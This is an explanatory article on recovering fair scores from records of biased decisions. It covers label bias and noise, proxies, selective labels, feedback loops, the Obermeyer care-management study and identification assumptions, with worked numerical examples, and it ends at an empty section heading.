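# Learning fair scores from records of biased decisions

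## How does the score a person gets differ from the score they deserve?

Employers, banks, insurers, universities and hospitals score people when they rate job applications, estimate the risk of a loan, or rank candidates for a course or treatment programme. Many of these scores now come from machine-learning models, programs that find a rule in past cases and apply it to new ones. If the people who gave the earlier scores scored some applicants worse than they deserved, the rule that best reproduces those scores will do the same to similar applicants. A branch of statistics and computer science tries to use such records to recover the scores people should have had.

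Suppose a firm scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and interviews anyone who reaches 65, but its reviewers mark older applicants down. A 58-year-old woman submits an application that deserves a 70. The reviewers give her a 62, so she gets no interview. The firm's files contain her application, her age and the 62, and they would look much the same if she had deserved a 62.

The firm in this example is invented, but real companies face similar complaints. In June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let most of a lawsuit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, go forward (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that its screening tools discriminate against people over 40. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only at job qualifications and never at traits such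 as age. The ruling did not settle who is right. Even if Workday's description is true, it would not be enough to settle the question, because a program that never sees a birth date can still learn to mark older people down using facts that go with age.

Call the 62 the observed score, Y. Call the 70 the fair score, Y\*: the score the same person would have received without the bias in question. The bias term, U, is the first minus the second, so that

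Y = Y\* + U

and, for this applicant, 62 = 70 − 8. Brotto, Loubes and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Models by Using Weakly Supervised Learning*, use this equation, with the symbol φ\* for the fair score. So far it is only bookkeeping, since any two numbers have a difference. It starts to matter once somebody makes a claim about how U behaves.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

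Reviewers make mistakes that have nothing to do with age. A tired reviewer might give 66 to an applicant who deserves 70, and one in a good mood might give 74. Let x be everything on file about a person, and E[U | x] the average of the error U among all people with that file. If E[U | x] is zero for every x, the errors are noise. They raise or lower individual scores but average out among people with the same file. If the average changes with x, the errors are bias. At the invented firm, the average is, say, −8 for applicants over fifty and zero for the rest.

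A sharp line at fifty is a simplification. Brotto and colleagues consider attributes such as age and wealth, which vary continuously, and they let both the average and the spread of U vary with them. A real mark-down might be a point or two at age 45 and eight points at 58. An intermediate case is reviewers who take five points off everybody. Their average error isn't zero, but it doesn't depend on who the applicant is and doesn't change the ranking, so it does harm only where the cut-off is fixed.

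*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the distinction with height. Repeated ruler measurements of the same person vary slightly because of the ruler's angle, the coarseness of its marks and human error. As long as the ruler has no systematic fault, their average settles on the true height. The heights people report on dating websites do have a systematic error, because both men and women add to their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging these reports overstates the height of both sexes and the difference between them.

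The same arithmetic applies to the firm. Suppose the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the files contain 100 applicants over fifty who all deserve a 70. Their average recorded score will be about 62, give or take 1. With 10,000 such applicants, it will be about 62, give or take 0.1. The extra records cut the margin of error tenfold but leave the average eight points too low, so an analyst who looks only at the margin of error will be more confident in the wrong number.

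Hiring more reviewers has a similar limit. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on panels of human judges, splits the variance of a panel's average error across candidates into a part common to all panels, a part specific to one panel, and a part from individual reviewers, which is inversely proportional to their number. Panel effects aside, if a quarter of applicants are over fifty and every reviewer marks them down by eight points, this shared bias contributes a variance of 8² × ¼ × ¾ = 12. Individual error contributes 100 with one reviewer, 25 with four and 1 with a hundred. The total falls from 112 to 37 to 13, but no number of reviewers can bring it below 12. Asking the same reviewer to score an application twice helps even less, because that person's private dislikes affect both scores.

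Work on machine learning has its own names for the two kinds of error. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses "label noise" for generic disagreement between the recorded label and the intended one, and "label bias" for systematic errors that go with a particular group, annotator, tool or protocol. (A label is the recorded outcome from which a model learns; here, the 62.)

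If noise averages to zero, fair scores can be recovered from plentiful data, but the selection itself may still not have been even-handed. An applicant who merits 70 and meets a reviewer with a standard deviation of 5 will fall below 65 about one time in six. Noise can also favour a group without any bias if one group's scores are noisier than another's, which *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) calls implicit variance. Suppose two groups have the same fair scores, averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Reviewers judge one group precisely, with noise of 2 points, and the other poorly, with noise of 10. About 7% of the first group will reach 65, and about 14% of the second, even though E[U | x] is zero throughout. This happens because 65 is well above the average, so large positive errors help applicants reach it, and the poorly judged group has more of those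 errors.

### Traits, measurements and decisions

The 70 presumably measures how well the applicant would do the job, which nobody can observe on the day she applies. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that much of the disagreement about fair algorithms comes from confusing three things, which they call spaces. The construct space holds the traits one would like to judge, the observed space holds the measurements one has, and the decision space holds the outcomes. In their example of university admissions, an admissions office may care about grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it has only a survey-based grit score to use when it admits or rejects applicants. In the hiring example, ability to do the job belongs to the construct space, the reviewers' 62 to the observed space, and the missing interview to the decision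 space. Y\* is then the number that a faithful measurement of the trait would have produced.

Each space has a distance, a measure of how far apart two people are, so Friedler and colleagues can define structural bias without knowing anyone's true ability. Structural bias is present when the step from traits to measurements distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. The firm is an extreme case. Two applicants over fifty who differ by ten points in merit still differ by ten points in the records, so distances within the group are unchanged. But an older and a younger applicant who both merit 70 have recorded scores of 62 and 70.

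Nobody can see the construct space, so reasoning about it requires assumptions. Friedler and colleagues set out two. Under "what you see is what you get", the distance between any two people is nearly the same in the measurements as in the traits. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of traits. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) defines both exactly. Under the first, the fair score equals the observed score, and under the second, the fair score is statistically independent of the group.

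Suppose the firm's records show an average score of 60 for younger applicants and 52 for older ones. The same records are consistent with either assumption. If the scores reflect merit accurately ("what you see is what you get"), the eight-point gap is a real difference in merit, the 58-year-old woman deserved her 62, and the firm was right not to interview her. If the two groups are equal in merit on average, the scoring produced the whole gap, and adding eight points back raises her score to 70, enough for an interview.

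The second correction also requires an assumption about how the mark-down varies among older applicants. We can use equality between groups to work out how far older applicants' scores fall short as a group, but not how the shortfall divides among them. If the reviewers had taken twelve points off weak older applicants and four off strong ones, the group averages could be the same, but our applicant, as a strong one, would merit 66 instead of 70.

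Yeom and Tschantz think neither extreme is likely to be true in practice, and they add intermediate positions in which a fraction α of the recorded disparity is real. They define α for categories, where the disparity between two groups is a difference in rates, but the idea carries over to the averages here. Her corrected score becomes 62 + 8(1 − α). At α = ½ she has 66 and an interview. The decision flips at α = ⅝. Using a fraction is a more honest way to put the question than all or nothing, but α is still hard to determine because it describes the construct space and is not in the firm's files.

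Some people believe "we're all equal" for a different reason. Friedler and colleagues point out that someone can accept that groups differ in measured achievement and still think a decision should ignore the difference, because it comes from circumstances such as the quality of a neighbourhood school. The mathematics is the same, but Y\* now represents a view about what people should be held responsible for, and people disagree about that.

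### When the fair score is a yes or a no

Many records show only whether the bank approved or refused the loan, without a score. For these cases, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define the "desert decision" as the decision a person rightfully deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. It is a two-valued version of the fair score. In their loan example, a bank computes a score from income, debts and past overdue payments, and the desert decision is 1 if that score clears the threshold and 0 otherwise. Our applicant's observed decision is 0, but her desert decision is 1 because her fair score of 70 clears the threshold of 65.

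Zhang and colleagues require that the desert decision be independent of the sensitive attribute (age, race, sex) given the relevant non-sensitive characteristics. They support this with a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, since, as they note, a coin toss also satisfies it, and a coin toss doesn't make anyone deserve a job. Recovering the desert decision from records requires further assumptions and a separate formula.

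A yes-or-no decision can differ from the deserved one through discrimination, when someone who deserves a yes gets a no, or through preferential treatment, when someone who deserves a no gets a yes. Zhang and colleagues summarise the two by θ, the probability that the observed and desert decisions differ. θ can be small even when many of the people who deserve a yes get a no. At the firm, the mark-down changes the outcome only for older applicants who merit at least 65 and less than 73, because those above that range pass despite it and those below would fail without it. Suppose a fifth of the older applicants fall in the range and older applicants are a quarter of the total. Then θ is 0.05. But if two fifths of the older applicants merit an interview, the firm has turned away half of those who deserved one. This is presumably why Zhang and colleagues also consider the two error rates separately.

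The yes/no form also limits which errors are possible. A score of 70 can come out too high or too low, so its errors can cancel, but a deserved yes can only stay a yes or become a no. The average of U among people who deserve a yes is therefore never above zero, even when the mistakes are perfectly random, so the earlier test for noise doesn't carry over. Instead, one compares how often people in each group get a decision other than the one they deserve.

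### What a model learns from the records

Now let the firm replace its reviewers with a model. To train it, the firm supplies several thousand past applications together with the score each one received. The program begins with some rule for turning an application into a number, compares its numbers with the recorded scores, and adjusts the rule to make the errors smaller, over and over. If it is penalised for the square of each error, the best rule it can reach is the average recorded score among people with the same file:

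E[Y | x] = E[Y\* | x] + E[U | x]

The last term is zero if the errors were noise and equals the bias if they were biased. In the biased case, the model will give an applicant like the 58-year-old woman a 62, without adding any bias of its own, because it accurately predicts the recorded scores. Testing the model on recorded scores that the firm held back won't reveal the problem, because those scores include the same mark-down. On that test, a model that correctly gave her 70 would appear to be eight points off.

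Suppose the firm removes age from the files, and nothing else in an application hints at it. The model can no longer distinguish older applicants from younger ones, so it spreads the eight-point penalty across everyone. If a quarter of applicants are over fifty, everyone loses two points. Our applicant gets 68 and an interview, while a younger one who deserves 66 gets 64 and no interview. In practice, applications contain many hints, such as a graduation year or the length of a career. The better these proxies reveal age, the closer the model comes to restoring the full eight-point penalty for older applicants alone.

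An experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) shows both patterns. It used seven datasets common in fairness research, including data on income, credit, crime and medical images. In the training data, the researchers deliberately changed a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, this is discrimination at a known rate, with the original labels standing in for the desert decisions. Ceccon and colleagues then tested the models ten times on unaltered labels and measured the gap between the groups in how often people with a favourable label got a favourable prediction.

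Changing 20% of the labels raised that gap from 0.08 to 0.21 for women in the income data, and from 0.01 to 0.09 for women in a set of chest images. At this level, the increase was statistically significant in four of the eight comparisons (the income data was used for two, one by sex and one by marital status). In the two datasets where ethnicity was hardest to predict from the other features, the gap did not grow significantly even when Ceccon and colleagues changed every favourable label in the disadvantaged group. But in both datasets, the rate of correct favourable predictions fell for the advantaged group as well as the disadvantaged one, much as everybody lost two points in the case above.

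Ceccon and colleagues also asked whether more records from the disadvantaged group would help. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were wrong, leaving the group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, and they conclude that omission may become preferable. The evidence is thin, because in five of those six the difference was smaller than its own standard deviation across runs. The conclusion does fit the arithmetic, which gives no reason to expect that adding mislabelled people will correct the labels. The "clean" labels throughout the experiment were the original ones, which may themselves have been biased, so the figures measure only the harm done by the added bias.

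No one can tell from the firm's own records, however many there are, whether a score of 62 is fair or is a deserved 70 that bias lowered by eight points. Estimating the deserved score, Y\*, requires polls, audits or assumptions from outside those records.

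## How do past decisions get into the recorded scores?

At the invented firm, bias enters the files directly when a reviewer marks an older applicant down and that mark is recorded. Bias can also enter without anyone writing a false number. An institution may record something convenient, such as spending, in place of what it wants to know, such as illness. A past decision may determine whose outcome anyone sees, or it may change the outcome itself. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Fairer reviewers would help the firm, but they wouldn't help a hospital that uses accurate spending figures as a measure of illness.

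### When a biased judge writes the score

Bias in a judge's decisions is hard to detect because someone has to measure separately what each person deserved. Police officers' decisions to ticket drivers for speeding are among the few that can be checked, because mobile phone movements give a rough measure of how fast people drive. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research that compared tickets with phone data and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for the amount of speeding. A model trained on tickets would rate drivers in the heavily ticketed neighbourhoods as more dangerous than equally fast drivers elsewhere. The comparison can't show whether officers there were harsher or just more numerous, but the model would make the same mistake either way.

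### When spending stands in for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

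The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile.

The scores predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so checking the scores against recorded spending would have revealed almost no problem.

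Obermeyer and colleagues then measured illness separately. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions from the diagnoses in electronic health records, and they looked at blood pressure and at laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. At the score that gave automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The clinical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher. The count of conditions may understate the gap, because doctors can only diagnose patients they see, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits.

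Differences in spending explain this. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Matching on the specific illnesses reduced the difference to $1,144. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that go with poverty, such as transport, work and childcare, and to how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. These differences don't appear in the overall averages, where Black patients cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker.

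To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the outcome to predict. They tested each model on patients who were not in the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target in training | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
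|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ modestly in how much spending or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. The study's best-known result, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The calculation uses illnesses from the year the algorithm was meant to forecast, so it measures the size of the gap but doesn't predict what a retrained model would achieve.

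The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Optum, the algorithm's maker, called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems also use many other data to select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, 2019). At this hospital, the other information made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

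New York's financial and health departments wrote to Optum's parent company about the algorithm in 2019, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database. In 2024, the federal government issued a rule requiring health providers to avoid biased decisions when they use clinical algorithms, as the American College of Radiology reported in *HHS Updates Regulations on Nondiscrimination and Algorithm Use* (2024). The rule covers tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, such as the algorithm in the study.

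Illness is itself a stand-in for how much the programme would help a patient, and the sickest patients may not be the ones it helps most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) found that patients on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, had fewer acute care visits when the programme selected them by predicted benefit rather than predicted risk. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but its result suggests that replacing cost with illness corrected only part of the mismatch.

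### When a decision hides or changes the outcome

Before a trial, an American judge may release a defendant or keep them in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk assessments that inform this choice, which predict whether a defendant will miss the court date or commit a new crime. A defendant in jail cannot miss the date, so nobody learns what they would have done if released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. Counting detained defendants as people who did not reoffend would make them look like the safest group in the data. Leaving them out means the model learns only from people whom judges released.

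Selective labels can even make a bias appear to run the other way. Suppose the invented firm hires everyone who scores 65 or more, then measures their work accurately. Its reviewers took eight points off older applicants, so the older people it hired all merit at least 73, while the younger ones merit at least 65. In the performance records, older employees do better than younger ones with the same reviewers' score. An analyst might conclude, with some justification, that the firm was too generous to the young. But the records contain no older employees who merit between 65 and 73, because the firm wrongly turned them away.

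A decision can also alter what happens to a person. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that drew on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points, Liu and colleagues report. Suppose a university gives such help to one group of students and withholds it from another, and half of each group would graduate without it. Its records will show graduation rates of 57% and 50%. Both numbers are accurate, but a model trained on them will treat a difference that the university created as a difference between the students. (Test scores that reflect years of poor schooling have a similar history, and they also raise the question of what a person deserves.)

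If the care programme studied by Obermeyer and colleagues had made its patients much healthier, their later health would have been a poor test of the algorithm that selected them. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

### When the inputs are wrong

In all these cases, the error is in Y, the recorded outcome, but the rest of the file, x, can contain the same kind of error. An arrest record, for example, depends on both what a person did and how many police were nearby. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that it takes fewer offences to build up a given record in a heavily policed neighbourhood than in a lightly policed one.

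A related problem is that public agencies often hold medical treatment records for families on Medicaid but not for families with private insurance. A mother whose private insurer paid for mental health treatment has a zero for it in the agency's data, as does a mother who never had any. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, study what happens when nothing in the data distinguishes the two zeros.

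Suppose there are equal numbers of publicly and privately insured mothers. In each group, half had four episodes of treatment and half had none, and each episode adds five points to a family's true risk. Each family's true risk is therefore either 20 or 0, and the average in both groups is 10. The agency's files record four episodes for the publicly insured mothers who had treatment and zero for everyone else.

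A model trained on these files with perfectly accurate outcomes learns to predict a risk of 20 for a recorded four. It learns to predict 6.7 for a recorded zero, because a third of the mothers with a zero had private treatment. On average, it gives the publicly insured group 13.3 and the privately insured group 6.7, although their true risks are equal. A publicly insured mother who never needed treatment gets 6.7 instead of 0 because the model can't tell her apart from privately insured mothers who did.

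Akpinar and colleagues tested this on birth records from an American county. They trained a model to predict whether child protective services would remove a newborn from the family within three years, then retrained it with the behavioural health fields set to zero for every mother not on Medicaid. When the models flagged up to a tenth of all families, the second flagged Medicaid families about 10% more often than the first. The original data probably already lacked some records of private treatment, so the full effect could be larger. Whether a flag does harm depends on how it is used. The researchers based their test on a county programme that offers voluntary support, but the same score could also prompt an investigation.

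Missing history can also keep people from getting help. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of developing it within ten years by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. Black participants were less likely to know their family history and less likely to report relatives with the disease, even though their own cancer rate was slightly higher. The absence of a reported history was therefore weaker evidence that they were at low risk.

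A model that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight on family history differ between the groups, Black participants' share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Other differences, such as access to screening, may account for some of the change, but the weaker link with family history persisted when the researchers controlled for income, education and insurance.

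### Wrong labels or too few people?

A common explanation for unfair models is that the training data contain too few people from a disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues tested this separately from their experiment that changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the labels unchanged and removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, but not from the test data. They used the same percentages when changing labels.

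The table gives the gap between men and women in the rate of correct favourable predictions, for two of the datasets.

| Dataset and change | None | 20% | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income data, women removed | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Income data, favourable labels changed | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Chest images, women removed | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chest images, favourable labels changed | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

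In the income data, changing a fifth of women's favourable labels to unfavourable did as much damage as removing every woman. Across all eight comparisons, removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in two and narrowed it in one, while changing all of the group's favourable labels widened it significantly in six.

The likely reason is that removing people takes away information, while changing their labels adds false information. If education and working hours predict income in much the same way for men and women, a model trained only on men will work tolerably well for women. It will fail where the relationship differs between groups. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) describes an algorithm for estimating blood oxygen that performed poorly for Black patients, probably because its developers had trained it mainly on White patients. The playbook adds that its team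 has found algorithms with the wrong target far more often in its own work. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing models, where it can reveal a problem.

They also propose a "data bias profile", a short set of measurements to accompany a dataset. One is the difference between the groups' shares of the data. Another is how accurately the remaining features predict the sensitive attribute. A third, meant to detect label bias, is how much harder it is for a model to separate favourable from unfavourable cases in the disadvantaged group. In nearly all the datasets, this third number rose as the researchers changed more labels.

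However, the label measure detects bias only when it makes labels harder to predict. At the invented firm, every older applicant loses the same eight points. If the files revealed age and contained everything else that went into the scores, a model could reproduce the firm's decisions without error in both groups, and the measure would be zero despite the bias.

### When a model's decisions train the next model

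Once an institution acts on a model's scores, those scores affect the records it will use to train the next model. In the simplest case, the model takes over the reviewers' job. If the firm then retrains the model every year on the scores it gave the year before, the eight-point mark-down will stay at eight points long after the last biased reviewer has left.

Suppose impartial reviewers score a random fifth of the applicants each year, and the model scores the rest. The average mark-down for older applicants in the new records is 6.4 points, so the next model learns a 6.4-point mark-down. The average falls to 5.1 the following year and 4.1 the year after that. Even with these fair scores, the firm needs three years to halve the bias, because most of its training data still comes from its own earlier models.

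A loop can also enlarge a difference. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 offences each. Police send 60% of their patrols to one and 40% to the other, and they record 30 offences in the first and 20 in the second. If they divide each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's recorded offences, the split will stay at 60–40. If instead they send 80% of patrols to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, the next count will be 40 against 10. The new figures will seem to justify the decision, although each neighbourhood still has 100 offences.

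Hidden outcomes make such errors harder to notice. If the firm's model rejects older applicants who merit a score of 70, none of them will have a work record that shows the rejection was wrong. When a decision changes the outcome, a good model can make the next one worse. If a care programme keeps its patients out of hospital, the records make them look like people who didn't need it, and a model trained on those records may assign their places to other people.

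The strength of the loop depends on whether people follow the model. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see a tool's recommendations about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so the tool can't have had much effect on later records.

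## What must be assumed to recover fair scores from biased records alone?

Suppose a bank's records show that it approved 60% of the loan applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B. Perhaps 60% of each group deserved a loan, and the bank refused a third of the deserving applicants in group B, or 20 of every 100 who applied. Or perhaps 60% of A and 40% of B deserved one, and the bank got every decision right. The records would look the same in both cases.

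More than one value of the fair approval rate fits the data, however many records there are, so statisticians say the rate is not identified. A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value.

Some assumptions narrow the range of possible fair rates, but more are needed to get a single number. Suppose the two groups are equally deserving, and the bank's only errors are refusing deserving applicants in B and approving undeserving ones in A. Then the fair rate they share must lie between 40% and 60%. It is 60% if the bank refused a third of the deserving applicants in B and made no mistakes in A. It is 40% if the bank made no mistakes in B and approved a third of the undeserving applicants in A. It could also be 50%, if the bank refused a fifth of the deserving applicants in B and approved a fifth of the undeserving ones in A.

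### A variable unrelated to the bias

Economists often meet this problem and deal with it by finding an instrumental variable, a quantity W that is related to people's characteristics but not to the errors in their scores. Brotto and colleagues write the requirement as E[U | W] = 0, which means that the errors average zero among people who share any given value of W. Averaging both sides of Y = Y\* + U among those people gives

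E[Y | W] = E[Y\* | W]

The left side can be calculated from the records, and the right side contains only fair scores.

*Fairness constraint in Structural Econometrics and Application to fair estimation* (Centorrino, Florens and Loubes, 2022) uses the example of a university whose past applicants from private schools have higher test scores. Families choose the school, and hidden reasons for the choice may also affect the scores. Suppose a fifth of families have connections that aren't recorded in the files, and all of these families use private schools. Examiners give their children eight points too many and everyone else two points too few, so the errors average zero. Fair scores average 55 for private-school applicants, connected or not, and 50 for the rest.

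Now let half the families win a lottery for free private-school places. Among the losers, only the connected fifth go to private schools. Among the winners, 70% do. Across all the records, private-school applicants average 57.4 and the others 48, so the gap looks like 9.4 points when it should be 5. But because the lottery is random, connections are equally common among winners and losers, and the errors average zero in both groups. The winners' recorded scores average 53.5 and the losers' average 51. If p and q are the fair averages for private and public schools, then

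0.7p + 0.3q = 53.5

0.2p + 0.8q = 51

and the only solution is p = 55 and q = 50. (Whether a university should reward the five points that go with private schooling is a separate matter, for which Centorrino and colleagues add a separate constraint.)

If the lottery had not changed anyone's school, both equations would read 0.2p + 0.8q = 51. The true values would still fit, but so would p = 63 and q = 48, and infinitely many other pairs. The general condition for a single solution, which econometricians call completeness, is that no function of people's characteristics, except zero, averages zero at every value of W. If two different fair-score functions both satisfied the equation, their difference would be a nonzero function that averages zero at every value of W, which the condition rules out. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable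 Estimators* (2026) explains completeness as having enough variation in the instrument to account for the variation in the characteristics. A lottery that people either win or lose gives only two equations, so it couldn't separate three kinds of school.

When characteristics vary continuously, an analyst cannot simply count equations to check completeness. *On the Testability of Identification in Some Nonparametric Models With Endogeneity* (Canay, Santos and Shaikh, 2013) showed that no useful test of completeness exists in general. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020) points out that many commonly used statistical models satisfy it automatically. This is convenient, but an analyst may then get a single answer because of the choice of model and not because of the records.

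Even when a single solution exists, it can be very unstable. Suppose the lottery had raised private-school attendance only from 20% to 22%. The winners' average would then exceed the losers' by 0.1 points, and the analyst would divide that by 0.02 to get the gap of 5. A sampling error of 0.1 in either average would move the answer to 0 or 10. With continuous characteristics some of this is unavoidable, because sharp wiggles in the fair score leave almost no trace in averages over W. The usual remedy, which Centorrino and colleagues adopt, is to choose the function φ that minimises

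‖r − Kφ‖² + λ‖φ‖²

where r is the recorded average at each W, Kφ is the average that φ would produce, and λ is a penalty on large values of φ. A bigger λ gives a steadier answer but pulls it further towards zero.

None of this would help the 58-year-old job applicant. Her reviewers only ever took points off, so their errors don't average zero. If that were the only problem, an instrument could still recover the differences between people's scores, though not the overall level. The bigger obstacle is that the mark-down depends on age. An instrument must be unrelated to the bias, which rules out any variable related to age, but a variable unrelated to age can't be used to learn how fair scores vary with age. Instruments suit biases that come from something outside the file, as the family connections did. Brotto and colleagues note that suitable instruments are often unavailable, and they use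 a polled sample instead.

### Three assumptions for yes-or-no decisions

For decisions with two outcomes, Zhang and colleagues also use an extra variable, but they let the bias depend on the sensitive attribute and restrict the form the bias can take. Let the sensitive attribute S be 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged group. Let Z be the extra variable, which they call auxiliary and which is also 0 or 1. For a loan, Z might record whether the applicant has a savings account. Let X be everything else relevant in the file.

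They start by assuming equal desert, meaning that the desert decision is independent of the group given everything else relevant (Y\* ⫫ S | Z, X).

They also assume one-way errors. Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a yes they don't deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group gets a no they don't deserve:

P(Y = 1 | Y\* = 0, S = 0, Z, X) = 0

P(Y = 0 | Y\* = 1, S = 1, Z, X) = 0

The opposite errors can occur at any rate below 100%. The assumption is strict because it excludes ordinary carelessness as well as reverse discrimination. For example, it fails if a loan officer misplaces the application of a deserving man from the advantaged group.

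Finally, they need Z to help predict what people deserve without affecting how unfairly people are treated. So Z must be related to Y\* among people with the same S and X, but unrelated to Y among people with the same S, X and Y\*. If a quarter of deserving disadvantaged applicants with savings accounts are refused, a quarter of those without accounts must be refused too.

We can see why these assumptions are enough by counting the unknowns at a fixed value of X. Applicants then fall into four kinds, one for each combination of S and Z. Each kind has an unknown fair approval rate and two unknown error rates, so there are twelve unknowns. The records supply only four numbers, the observed approval rates for each kind.

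| Assumptions so far | Fair rates | Error rates | Unknowns in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Equal desert | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| and one-way errors | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| and Z doesn't affect the errors | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The four that remain are the fair rates τ₀ and τ₁ (for Z = 0 and Z = 1), the share α of deserving disadvantaged applicants who are refused, and the share β of undeserving advantaged applicants who are accepted. Write μ with two subscripts for an observed approval rate, S first and then Z. The four equations are

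μ₀₀ = τ₀(1 − α) and μ₀₁ = τ₁(1 − α)

μ₁₀ = τ₀ + (1 − τ₀)β and μ₁₁ = τ₁ + (1 − τ₁)β

Equal numbers of equations and unknowns don't guarantee a single solution, but here there is one. Dividing the two equations for the disadvantaged group removes α and leaves the ratio of the fair approval rates, τ₁/τ₀. In the advantaged group, the observed refusal rates are (1 − τ₀)(1 − β) and (1 − τ₁)(1 − β), so dividing those removes β and leaves the ratio of the fair refusal rates. Only one pair of fair rates has both ratios:

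τ_z = μ₀_z(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) / [μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁)], for z = 0 or 1

Suppose that 30% of applicants without a savings account deserve a loan and 60% of those with one do. The bank refuses 25% of deserving disadvantaged applicants and accepts 10% of undeserving advantaged ones. Its records will then show these approval rates:

| Group | No savings account | Savings account |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 0.225 | 0.45 |
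| Advantaged | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Someone who sees only this table can calculate the denominator, 0.45 × 0.63 − 0.225 × 0.36 = 0.2025. The fair rates are then 0.225 × 0.27 / 0.2025 = 0.3 and 0.45 × 0.27 / 0.2025 = 0.6. The error rates are α = 1 − 0.225/0.3 = 0.25 and β = 1 − 0.63/0.7 = 0.1.

The formula compares how much Z changes the approval rate in each group. Having a savings account raises an applicant's actual chance of deserving a loan by 30 points. Among disadvantaged applicants, it raises the approval rate by only 22.5 points, because the bank rejects a quarter of those who deserve a loan. Among advantaged applicants, it raises the rate by 27 points, because the bank approves a tenth of those who don't deserve one. Without Z, the bank's records would give only two approval rates for three unknowns, and the fair rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

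### What the records can refute

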